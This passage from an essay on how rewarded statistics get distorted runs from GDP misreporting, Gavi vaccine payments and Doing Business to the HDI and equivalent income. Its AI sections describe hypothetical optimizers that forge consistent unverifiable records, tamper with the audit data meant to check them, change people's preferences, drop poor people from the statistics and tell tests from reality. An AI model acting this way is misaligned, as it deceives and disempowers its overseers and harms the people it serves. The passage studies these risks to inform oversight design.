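National governments can also exaggerate, and nobody above them corrects their figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as economies grow and which governments can't easily fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, the study covered 184 countries and used light data from 1992 to 2013.

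Light and GDP grow at different rates even in countries that report GDP honestly, so Martinez compared how much reported GDP rose for a given increase in light in autocracies and in democracies. Suppose 10 per cent more light usually goes with 3 per cent more GDP in democracies but 4 per cent more in autocracies. Then either autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, or they are overstating their growth by a third. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

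To support the second explanation, Martinez showed that differences in economic structure and level of development don't account for the pattern. The timing is more persuasive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the extra growth was larger when the economy was weak and in the year before an election. In poor countries that had qualified for grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for the poorest, the extra growth appeared only after incomes passed the limit for this aid. Until then, a higher figure could have cost them money. It is hard to see why the relationship between light and real output would change at the same moment.

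In a Harris School of Public Policy *Q&A*, Martinez explains that autocracies inflate growth in public investment and government consumption, which nobody else measures. They don't inflate figures that outsiders can verify, such as those for international trade, which trading partners also record.

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence. The earlier version, which covered fewer countries and years, estimated it at between 15 and 30 per cent in the most autocratic regimes. The method also shows only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do. Democracies may exaggerate too, in which case the true figure for autocracies is higher than 35 per cent. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent preceded a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who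 intended to support the government.

### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi began offering poor countries money to vaccinate more children. After an initial period of support, it paid each government $20 for every additional child that the government itself reported had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Lim et al. (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official reports with household surveys, in which interviewers question parents and check vaccination cards. The study covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), officially reported coverage rose from 81 to 90 per cent after Gavi's launch in 1999, while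 coverage in the surveys rose from 69 to 74 per cent. In the countries eligible for Gavi's payments, governments reported about 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but Lim et al. estimated about 7.4 million. Gavi paid out $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimates.

These figures don't prove that the reward caused the exaggeration. The gap between reports and surveys was already 12 percentage points in 1999, before Gavi had paid anyone, and it grew to 16. Clinics can overreport without meaning to deceive, for example by using an old census that underestimates the number of children in their district. Surveys also have errors, because parents forget and lose cards.

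*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) addressed this problem by using measles vaccination in African countries as a comparison. The same clinics gave both vaccines and the same ministries reported them, but Gavi's reward did not depend on measles vaccination. The gap widened more for the vaccine that earned the reward, whereas bad censuses or careless clerks should have widened both gaps equally. This is better evidence that money affected the reports, although it can't show whether the false numbers came from the ministries or the clinics.

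Sandefur and Glassman found that governments can also be misled. Kenya abolished primary-school fees in 2003 and began paying schools a grant for each pupil. Official enrolment then climbed, while household surveys showed much less change. The grants gave schools a reason to exaggerate their enrolment to the government, and a minister who relied on official statistics would have believed the policy was working far better than it was.

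Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments* (2008) reported that Gavi froze the payments after Lim et al. published their study. Gavi defended the programme, stressing that the study had found no misuse of funds, and maintained that paying for performance had got more children vaccinated. The World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates.

Some evidence supported Gavi. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries whose vaccination data was audited twice between 2002 and 2005. The audits sampled 421 health units in 72 districts. Reporting quality improved, and coverage rose in eight of the nine countries. But the study had no comparison group without the reward, so the countries might have improved anyway. An audit that compares a country's totals with clinic records also can't detect vaccinations that a clinic recorded but never gave.

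The surveys suggest that vaccination did increase, by about half as much as governments reported. A donor might reasonably consider that increase worth the money. But the official figures alone could not have shown a donor whether a programme worked half as well as it seemed or didn't work at all.

### A ranking that governments wanted to climb

Governments will try to improve a statistic even when nobody pays them to. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that eventually covered 190 economies. Its staff asked lawyers, accountants and other experts how many steps, how many days and how much money an imaginary standard company would need to do things like register, connect to the electricity grid or enforce a contract. They combined the answers into a ranking that newspapers all over the world reported.

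In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking by 2018. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50. In the 2020 edition, Russia was 28th and India was 63rd, up from 142nd five years earlier. Some of the reforms behind such climbs were useful, even if governments made them to improve their rank. For example, registering a company online saves founders several trips to government offices.

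But the questions were narrow enough for governments to target them. They concerned one kind of company in a country's largest business city, or its two largest in the most populous countries, so India could rise in the ranking by making changes only in Delhi and Mumbai. The answers also described the time a company would need if it followed the rules. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these times with the waits that real firms reported in surveys and found almost no relationship. Firms in the same country often reported very different waits because some had connections. A government could therefore shorten the official procedure and rise in the ranking without shortening the wait for ordinary firms.

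The people who compiled the World Bank's Doing Business ranking eventually came under pressure too. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and later corrected figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China had come 78th in the 2018 edition but should have been 85th. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2021 that the changes to China's data appeared to result from pressure by the Bank's leadership, while the Bank was asking its member governments to support an increase in its capital. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by then ran the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role, and the Fund's board kept her in the job. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021.

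Nobody had rewarded the Bank's staff for placing China higher. But the governments they graded also owned the Bank, and some paid it for advice on reforms that could improve their rank. The corruption came through the institution that did the measuring, whereas Campbell's law usually brings to mind the people whose performance an indicator measures.

The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready* or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. Instead of an overall ranking, it gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, for the public services that help firms comply with them, and for how efficiently both work in practice. Surveys of real firms supply some of the data, and the Bank publishes detailed data and methods so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. B-READY also gives credit for some rules that benefit workers or the environment, which the old report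 mostly treated as costs to firms or ignored.

The surveys are probably the most valuable change, because rewriting a regulation doesn't by itself change how long firms remember waiting. Dropping the overall ranking may help less than it seems to, since any newspaper can average the three scores and publish a ranking. The Bank also still grades the governments that own it.

### Better teaching in subjects that earned no bonus

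The strongest evidence in favour of paying for a statistic comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 rural government primary schools to three groups. In 100 schools, teachers could each earn a bonus based on their own pupils' improvement in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the average improvement across the whole school. The remaining 100 had no bonus. A typical bonus was about 3 per cent of a teacher's yearly pay.

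After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The gain in maths would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Pupils also improved on unfamiliar questions that required understanding, so teachers had not merely drilled them in standard ones.

Pupils in the bonus schools did better in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, even though teachers earned no bonuses for these subjects and the multitask model gives a reason to fear that they would suffer. In a later paper, Muralidharan reported that pupils who had spent all five years of primary school in the programme, with individual bonuses for their teachers, were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.52 in science. Bonuses based on the whole school's results had a smaller effect.

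The more general version of the model can explain this. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, so teaching one subject makes it easier to teach another. The teachers also had time to spare. They were absent on about a quarter of school days, and many of those present weren't teaching when observers visited. The bonus didn't reduce absence, but teachers in the bonus schools more often reported setting extra homework, holding extra classes and giving practice tests. They could do this extra work without putting less effort into science.

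A similar experiment in Kenya was less successful. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 schools. At half of them, teachers could win prizes if the school's pupils did well in district exams. Scores rose in the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not in others, and the gains faded after the programme ended. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework.

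### What separated the good cases from the bad

The accuracy of the statistics depended heavily on who produced them. In Andhra Pradesh, an independent organization set and marked the tests that determined teachers' bonuses. Chinese local governments and the health ministries that Gavi paid reported their own results. Autocracies exaggerated only the parts of GDP that nobody else could check. Many of the officials who misreported would therefore probably have been honest if someone else had kept a second count.

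Independent measurement stops people from inventing the number, but they can still raise it in ways that achieve little, as the Kenyan teachers did. Success also depends on how hard it is to score well without doing the job well. This was harder in Andhra Pradesh, where pupils had to answer unfamiliar questions, than in *Doing Business*, where a new regulation could be enough to raise the score.

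The effect of a reward also depends on where the extra effort comes from. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers had plenty of unused time, so they could do more for the measured subjects without taking anything from the others. In a hospital whose nurses already work at full capacity, a bonus for one treatment would probably take effort away from the rest. This suggests that rewarding a metric works best at the beginning, while there is still waste to eliminate, and gets more dangerous as the waste runs out. The models of proxy failure in the previous section show the same pattern.

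The size of the reward probably matters too, though these cases differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. An autocrat whose survival may depend on the growth rate has much more reason to cheat than a teacher who would be risking a career for a possible gain of 3 per cent of a year's pay.

In every case, someone found the problem, or ruled it out, by checking a measure that wasn't tied to rewards. Household surveys revealed the problem with the vaccination figures, satellite data revealed the problem with the growth figures, and tests in science and social studies showed that the Indian teachers had not neglected other subjects. These measures worked as audit criteria because the people being checked had no reason to distort them and, in most cases, no way to do so.

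### From officials to AI systems

The central result of the multitask model requires only that tasks compete for a scarce resource and that the reward covers some but not all of them, so it doesn't depend on human psychology. An AI system that ran a health service with vaccinations as its objective wouldn't get tired, but it would face the nurse's choice on a much larger scale, because it could move budgets, buildings and thousands of nurses' hours from unmeasured care to vaccination.

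Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is harder to apply to AI. A flat salary works in their model because the nurse is willing to do eight hours of useful work anyway and will divide it as the clinic asks. A system trained only to raise the number of vaccinations would not have that willingness. But governments and donors often offer bonuses because they need to motivate people, and an AI system doesn't need a bonus to keep working. Its developers could train it to carry out instructions in general and leave the metric out of its training, which is the closest equivalent to a flat salary. Whether the system would then do the unmeasured tasks would depend on how well that training had worked.

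Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting up jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Developers could similarly limit a strong optimizer to a narrow task, such as scheduling vaccine deliveries. This is much less practical for a progress metric, because almost everything that happens in a country can affect GDP or life expectancy.

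Officials knew roughly which of their figures outsiders could verify, and they tended to exaggerate only the others. This should worry anyone who plans to audit an AI system, because a capable system could identify the unverifiable statistics far more precisely and produce false records that agreed with one another. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI auditors and automatic monitors would catch this, since the history of officials can't settle it.

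That history is also a poor guide to how large the damage could be. Most of the distortions in these cases were comparable to adding a third to the growth rate. That is bad, but it still means most of the reported growth was real. At least one case was far worse. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from the countryside partly because of those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The officials needed no special skill to help cause it, because the government acted on their numbers and punished people who contradicted them.

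In the milder cases, the limits on officials' power protected both the public and the checks on official statistics. A provincial leader who wants to inflate GDP has to involve statisticians and company managers, any of whom might expose the scheme, and usually has only a few years in the post. A health minister could not easily alter the answers that thousands of parents gave to survey interviewers, and a dictator could not change what a satellite had recorded. An AI system with access to the survey databases and satellite images might be able to alter both. Anyone using these checks on such a system would have to protect them from it, which people checking on officials seldom had to do.

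Developers have one advantage over governments: they can put the same AI system through the same simulated situation a thousand times, changing one thing at a time. Nobody could rerun Liaoning's economy with a different reward to see whether its officials would still have lied. But the results will reliably predict how the system behaves in the real world only if it can't tell the simulation from reality.

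## GDP, the Human Development Index and other weighted indices

People who want a government to maximize a single number usually pick economic growth, and they have strong evidence on their side. *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing* (Pritchett, 2024) concedes that no economist has ever thought national output was itself a measure of well-being. It argues that countries that become rich almost always end up with healthy, educated and well-housed people, and that countries that stay very poor do not. Pritchett calls this "a fact, but not a theorem", because it could have turned out otherwise.

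### The case for growth

Basic living conditions vary with GDP per person in a very regular way. Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) draws on work by Pritchett and Lewis to compare GDP per person with a score for nutrition, medical care, water, sanitation, shelter and safety. Every country in the poorest fifth scores very badly. The score climbs steeply as GDP rises, then levels off at around $40,000 a person, by Devpolicy's estimate. More growth would therefore greatly improve these basics in a poor country but barely change them in the United States.

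Growth can also raise consumption far more than aid programmes do. In Niger, adding psychological and social support to a cash-transfer programme raised people's consumption from $1.70 to $1.88 a day, which was excellent value because the support cost so little. In Vietnam, growth raised the median person's consumption from $1.87 a day to $8.87 by 2012. Pritchett favours cost-effective programmes, but doubts that ten times as much support in Niger would have had ten times the effect.

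Growth also has an advantage over narrower targets such as reducing the share of people below a poverty line, which would make a government's priorities depend on where the line is drawn. By Pritchett's estimates, a 10 per cent rise in median consumption in Nigeria in 2010 would have cut poverty by 5.6 percentage points with the line at $1.90 a day, but by only 1.3 points with the line at $5.50. In Mexico in 2015, the same rise would have cut it by 0.2 points with the lower line and 6.7 points with the higher one. An optimizer targeting the lower line would have almost no reason to help anyone in Mexico. In Nigeria, it would lift people who were a few cents below the line over it and leave the poorest where they were.

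The economist Tyler Cowen goes further than Pritchett and wants societies to maximize growth in "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP. Schwarz (2019) quotes the definition of Wealth Plus as the total value produced in a period, including leisure, household production and environmental amenities. Econlib's *How Important Is Economic Growth and Can We Do Much About It* traces the argument to three premises: that greater Wealth Plus makes people happier, that a benefit in the distant future counts as much as the same benefit now, and that ethics is mostly utilitarian but includes some basic human rights. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year reaches 7.2 times its original size after a century, while one growing at 1 per cent reaches only 2.7 times. If the people alive then count fully, a small change in the growth rate matters more than almost any other policy.

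Wealth Plus can't yet serve as an optimizer's objective because nobody has settled what it includes. A review in Comment complains that Cowen keeps adding attributes, including health, as the book goes on. Another review, the Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, says it should be called "Income Plus" because wealth is a stock and income is a flow. The distinction matters because an optimizer told to increase the flow could fell a forest and sell the timber, while one told to increase the stock would have to subtract the lost forest.

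Economists have been trying to build such a measure for half a century. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, recount that William Nordhaus and James Tobin adjusted national output for leisure, unpaid work and environmental damage in 1972, and called the result "primitive and experimental". In 1989 Herman Daly and John Cobb produced an index that also accounted for income distribution. By that index, welfare in many rich countries stagnated or fell after the mid-1980s while GDP kept rising. Whether GDP and Wealth Plus grow together thus depends heavily on which items someone adds to output and what price they put on each.

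### Growth without workers

Cowen opposes redistribution that slows growth but accepts some that speeds it up, such as the programmes against malnutrition he mentions in Cato Unbound. One reason these programmes can help growth is that well-fed children become more productive workers. If machines did all the work, that reason would no longer apply, and an AI maximizing growth might use farmland for something that adds more to growth than feeding people. Only the human rights in Cowen's theory would rule this out.

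*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues more generally that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and then make what those workers want to buy. Governments can't entirely ignore the people they need as taxpayers and soldiers. AI systems that replaced people in these roles would weaken these incentives, and people could lose most of their influence without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting for a share of the output or owning shares in the firms would be enough to protect people, because AI could be weakening their influence over politics and culture at the same time.

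Pritchett's own framework shows where the link between growth and well-being could break. To find how much a period of growth improves some measure of well-being, divide the population into income groups, and for each group multiply

share of population × growth in the group's consumption × responsiveness of well-being to consumption at that level.

When the results are added up, growth that goes only to people who are already rich contributes almost nothing, because the last factor is close to zero for them. Pritchett accepts this, but finds that it has seldom mattered much, because growth rates differ far less within a country than between countries. In Bangladesh the richest tenth gained about one percentage point a year more than the poorest tenth, and poverty still fell greatly. Pritchett's finding comes from economies in which most people worked for a living. Samans and colleagues expect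 AI, along with climate change, to widen the gap between average output and the living standards of the median person.

In an economy without workers, output could even grow with no gain to any household, because GDP includes the machines and buildings that firms buy as well as what people consume. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households consume 80 of them. AI-run firms then build factories that build more factories, until output reaches 1,000 units and households still consume 80. Real GDP has grown tenfold, but people don't eat better or live longer.

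Oil income is the nearest thing to a test of growth that needs few workers. The United Nations Development Programme's table *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) puts income per person in 2023 at $46,959 in Guyana, which has had an offshore oil boom, and $47,260 in New Zealand. But life expectancy was 70.2 years in Guyana and 82.1 in New Zealand, and adults had on average 8.7 years of schooling against 12.9. Some of this gap may close, since Guyana's oil income is very new. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, and its life expectancy is 83.3 years. Norwegians had elections and strong trade unions before oil was discovered, so they could insist on a share. Growth without workers can evidently serve people who have some other way to claim a share of the proceeds, but a growth target doesn't give them that power, and an optimizer might meet the target more easily by taking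 it away.

For a finance minister in a poor country, growth is about as good an objective as any single number can be. The evidence for having a powerful AI system maximize growth is much weaker, because growth may have correlated with human welfare only while economies depended on human labour, and such a system could remove that dependence.

### How the Human Development Index works

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known attempt to put other goods beside income. UNDP has published it since 1990, and Amartya Sen's work on what people are able to do and be inspired it. It covers health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the calculation, which begins by giving each indicator a score between 0 and 1 according to where it falls between two fixed "goalposts". Benin's figures for 2023 look like this:

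| | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at | Benin | Benin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The score for life expectancy is (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20). The two schooling scores are calculated the same way, and their average, 0.396, is the education score. For income, UNDP takes logarithms first, so the score is ln(3,806/100) / ln(75,000/100). Doubling a country's income therefore adds the same amount to its score whether it starts at $1,000 or $10,000. This reflects the idea that an extra dollar does less for people who already have more money.

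UNDP then takes the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. For Benin this gives (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515. Until 2010 UNDP took their plain average, so a country could make up for a very low score in health with a high one in income, point for point. A geometric mean makes this harder. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same plain average as three scores of 0.7, but their geometric mean is only 0.62.

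According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years. Before 2020 it had been rising by about 0.005 a year. A rise of roughly 2 per cent in average world income would add 0.001 to the index even if health and education didn't improve.

### The price of a year of life

The HDI's implied trade-off between income and length of life follows from its formula. Write *L* for life expectancy, *Y* for income per person and *Y*min for the income that scores zero. For small changes, the index stays the same if the income score rises by the same percentage as the health score falls. Losing a year of life expectancy reduces the health score by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20). An extra dollar of income raises the income score by a fraction 1/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/*Y*min)). The yearly income that makes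 up for one lost year of life is therefore

*Y* × ln(*Y*/*Y*min) / (*L* − 20).

Iceland came first and South Sudan last in UNDP's 2025 Human Development Index, and *Global utvikling i krabbegir* (Zachrisen, 2026) reports the same for the 2026 ranking. In South Sudan, where income is $688 per person and life expectancy is 57.6 years, the index treats an extra year of life as equal to about $35 of yearly income per person, or 5 per cent of income. In Iceland, where the figures are $69,117 and 82.7 years, the extra year is equal to about $7,200, or 10 per cent. If UNDP still used a plain average, the value would be about 10 per cent of income in every country, which is $70 in South Sudan. UNDP adopted the geometric mean to encourage balance, but the change halved the value of a year of life in South Sudan.

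The figures were far more extreme when the new formula first appeared. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the 2010 index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's yearly income by 52 cents a person but shortened the average life by a year would have raised its score. The value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, though income was only 460 times higher.

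Much of this came from the choice of zero point. In 2010 the index gave a zero score to an income of $163. Zimbabwe's recorded income was $176, so its income score was tiny and almost any growth raised it by a large percentage. With today's zero point of $100, the implied value of life in Zimbabwe would have been about $3.70. That is still very little, but a technical decision changed the value sevenfold, which suggests that nobody had deliberately chosen either figure.

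The economist Sudhir Anand made a related complaint, that the new index goes against the principle that a life has equal value in rich and poor countries. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that this confuses two things. Economists describe the state of a society with a social welfare function, which has the form

*W*(*U*₁, *U*₂, …, *U*ₙ).

Each *U* measures how well one individual's life is going, and *W* combines these measures into a judgement of how well the whole group is doing. Fleurbaey treats a country's HDI as a *U*. An extra year adds more to a life with good food, schooling and health than to one without, so it should add more to Iceland's HDI than to South Sudan's. *W* determines how much priority each country should get, and a *W* that favours the worse off can still rank saving lives in South Sudan first. The difference in HDI gains is a problem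 only if someone uses the national HDIs themselves to judge the whole world, for example by adding them up.

This answers Anand well. Even someone who added up the national indices would value an extra year of life in Iceland only about one and a half times as much as one in South Sudan, since it raises Iceland's index by about 0.005 and South Sudan's by 0.003. The ratio in dollars is over 200 mainly because an extra dollar raises South Sudan's index so much more than Iceland's. But Ravallion's 52-cent example concerns one country, and giving priority to poor countries cannot correct a bad trade-off between income and life within Zimbabwe. A government that wanted to raise its own HDI would still make that trade-off.

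The HDI also implies a monetary value for schooling, which Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found to be many times what schooling returns in earnings. In South Sudan's HDI today, an extra year of average adult schooling would make up for losing about 3.3 years of life expectancy. Ravallion proposed a different index with more moderate trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this alternative has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. The HDI may therefore be the better choice for judging which countries are doing well, but in an objective the trade-offs matter more than the ranking.

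### Maximizing the HDI

An AI system that ran South Sudan with the country's HDI as its objective would approve a mine that raised income by $40 a person and polluted enough water to shorten the average life by a year, because the HDI would rise slightly. It would approve a second such mine, and a third, as long as each raised income by enough to offset the lost year in the index. The income needed to offset a year increases as income rises and lives get shorter, so the system would eventually stop approving mines, but by then people might have lost many years of life that they would never have given up for so little money.

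The education score also depends on years spent in school, not on learning. The system could raise it by enrolling every child until expected schooling reached 18 years, even if the classrooms had no teachers.

An AI maximizing the HDI would gain nothing from improvements beyond the index's upper goalposts. UNDP caps income per person at $75,000, a level nine countries exceeded in 2023, and income above the cap doesn't raise a country's HDI. Norway's income per person was $112,710, so Norwegians could lose a third of it without any change in their index. The AI would give up that entire third, if necessary, to add one week to life expectancy. It would also have no reason to raise life expectancy above 85, a level that Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino already exceed.

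Caps also limit harmful trade-offs, though. Iceland is so close to the income cap that no amount of extra income could make up for losing more than about nine months of life expectancy in the index. An optimizer that reached every cap would also have no further reason to sacrifice the goods the index leaves out. But optimizing the HDI could do a lot of harm before then, because most countries are far from the caps.

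An optimizer could also raise the HDI by changing who is in the population. In a country of ten million people, where nine million have incomes of $20,000 and one million have incomes of $2,000, the average is $18,200. If the government expels the poor million, the average rises to $20,000, although nobody's income has gone up. Giving visas only to rich and healthy people could also raise the country's HDI. An AI system in charge of the whole world couldn't expel anyone, but it could discourage births wherever children were likely to be poor. One remedy is to judge a policy by what happens to everybody who lived in the country at the start, wherever they live afterwards, but this doesn't account for people who are never born.

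Another weakness of the world's HDI is that UNDP calculates it from world averages, so an extra dollar counts the same whether it goes to a farmer in South Sudan or a banker in Norway. For countries, UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which lowers each score in the index according to how unequally people share what it measures. If one person earns $1,000 and another $9,000, the geometric mean of their incomes is $3,000, which is 40 per cent below their average of $5,000, so the income score falls by 40 per cent. These adjustments lower Nepal's index from 0.622 to 0.437.

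This version of the index would give an optimizer a reason to help the poor, the sick and the uneducated, but it doesn't measure whether they are the same people. UNDP acknowledges this and explains that measuring the overlap would require data on income, health and education from a single survey in each country. Suppose half of a country is poor and half dies young. The adjusted index is the same whether the poor or the rich die young, so an optimizer would concentrate every misfortune on one group if doing so took slightly fewer resources.

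Neither version includes political freedom or the natural world. On UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index, countries with low HDIs average 0.62 and those with very high HDIs average 0.61. An auditor can therefore learn practically nothing from a rising HDI about how a country treats nature, at least as that index measures it. An AI optimizing the HDI would preserve a forest only if doing so helped health, schooling or income.

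### Indices that start from individual lives

Fleurbaey (2026) points out in *On dashboards and indicators* that the HDI's weights are equal because nobody had a reason to make them unequal. Economists who dislike this have tried to derive the weights from a theory of what makes a life better for the person living it.

In *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2016), Jones and Klenow combine consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality into one measure of welfare. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or when they will die. The country's welfare is the factor by which consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied to make life as a random American equally attractive. France's income per person was about two-thirds of the American level, but its welfare was about 92 per cent of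 the American level because the French live longer, work less and are more equal.

Leaving out leisure and inequality, the factor *λ* follows from

ln *λ* = ln(*c*/*c*US) + *u* × (*e* − *e*US)/*e*US.

Here *c* is consumption, *e* is life expectancy, and *u* is how much a year of life is worth at the country's level of consumption. Jones and Klenow base *u* on estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If *u* is 5 at the American level of consumption and changes with the logarithm of consumption, a country with 20 per cent lower consumption and 5 per cent higher life expectancy than the United States has a *λ* of about 1.02. The longer lives slightly more than make up for the lower consumption.

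Basing an index on a theory doesn't necessarily raise the value it places on life in poor countries, however. South Sudan's income is less than 1 per cent of the American level. If income is used in place of consumption, *u* falls from 5 to about 0.33, and a year of life in South Sudan is worth about $4 of yearly income, far less than the HDI's $35. Any index that assumes an extra year is worth little to someone very poor will place a low value on that person's life. Showing that people in South Sudan value their lives more highly than that would require finding out what they would give up to live longer.

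Equivalent income tries to use such preferences directly. Fleurbaey (2016), in *Equivalent income*, defines it as the income that would leave a person as satisfied as they are now if everything else in their life were at a reference level, such as good health. If *d*₁ is a person's income and the other *d*ₖ are things like health or employment, with reference levels *d*ₖ*, the formula is

*u* = *f*₁⁻¹( *f*₁(*d*₁) + Σ (*w*ₖ/*w*₁) × [*f*ₖ(*d*ₖ) − *f*ₖ(*d*ₖ*)] ).

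The functions *f* put each good on a suitable scale, and the ratios *w*ₖ/*w*₁ measure how much the person cares about each good relative to income. Suppose a woman earns $30,000 and her health is 6 out of 10, where 9 is the reference level. If *f*₁ is the logarithm and her ratio for health is 0.2, her equivalent income is 30,000 × e^(0.2 × (6 − 9)), or about $16,500. She would be just as satisfied with that income and health at the reference level. Someone who cared less about health would have a higher equivalent income in the same situation.

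Fleurbaey then combines everyone's equivalent income into one figure with an average that gives more weight to the worse off:

*W* = ( (1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*ρ*) )^(1/(1−*ρ*)).

The number *ρ* measures aversion to inequality. Suppose one person's equivalent income is $10,000 and another's is $40,000. If *ρ* is 0, *W* is the ordinary average, $25,000. If *ρ* is 2, *W* is $16,000, and an extra dollar for the poorer person counts 16 times as much as one for the richer. As *ρ* grows, *W* approaches $10,000, the poorer person's equivalent income.

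This repairs several faults in the HDI. The price of a year of life comes from people who would have to live with the trade-off. The formula evaluates each person's whole situation before averaging, so *W* falls when misfortunes are concentrated on the same people. Researchers can also apply the idea without measuring every aspect of life. For example, *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy* (Da Costa, 2025) compares Europe and the United States using an equivalent income that accounts for inequality in both income and lifespan within each country.

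### What an optimizer could still exploit

An AI system with *W* as its objective could cheat in a new way, by trying to change what people want. If it persuaded the woman with poor health to care less about health, so that her ratio fell from 0.2 to 0.05, her equivalent income would rise from $16,500 to $25,800 while she stayed just as ill. Researchers have to ask people about their preferences or infer them from choices, and *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and Decancq, 2026) surveys the methods. Accurate measurement alone would not solve the problem, because the woman's new preferences would be real. A better defence would be to fix the ratios before the system starts optimizing and keep it away from later surveys, but the index would then gradually stop reflecting the preferences of people whose values changed for good reasons.

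The incentive to change who is counted becomes even stronger. If the poorer of the two people in the last example disappeared from the statistics, the ordinary average would rise 60 per cent, from $25,000 to $40,000. With *ρ* at 2, *W* would rise 150 per cent, from $16,000 to $40,000. An index that puts more weight on the worst off gives an optimizer more reason both to help them and to get rid of them, and the optimizer would do whichever was easier.

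Equivalent income describes how people are living now, so it is also a poor guide to the future. A society can raise it for years by using up groundwater or letting its power stations deteriorate. Blanchet and Fleurbaey think equivalent income fits well with national accounts, but that an overall measure of sustainability is much harder to produce because it requires projections far beyond what statistical offices do. An optimizer judged by such projections would have a reason to tamper with the model that produces them.

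Somebody also has to choose the list of goods, the reference levels and *ρ*, and reasonable people disagree about all three. Fleurbaey argues that egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians each need a different index. A libertarian might measure how much of their market income people keep after tax and conclude that the middle class is worse off than the poor. Fleurbaey thinks no pluralist society could agree on one index and recommends publishing several. The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) likewise had a mandate to recommend a limited set of indicators, not one number.

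Auditors can easily follow this advice by calculating all four indices after an AI system has acted. If the system has made things worse by the standards of three of the four schools, they know where to start investigating. Someone building an optimizer, however, has to choose one index or decide how much weight to give each.

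## Life satisfaction and other self-reports of well-being

A government can ask people how their lives are going instead of choosing weights for income, health and schooling. Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked a sample of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The ONS also asks how worthwhile they find the things they do, how happy they felt the day before and how anxious they felt that day. In early 2026 average life satisfaction was 7.5, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

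### The price of a point

Economists call one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains that the classical utilitarian measure of a population's well-being adds up these points, counting every person and every point on the scale equally. Raising ten people from 7.0 to 7.1 for a year is then worth as much as raising one person from 2 to 3 for a year.

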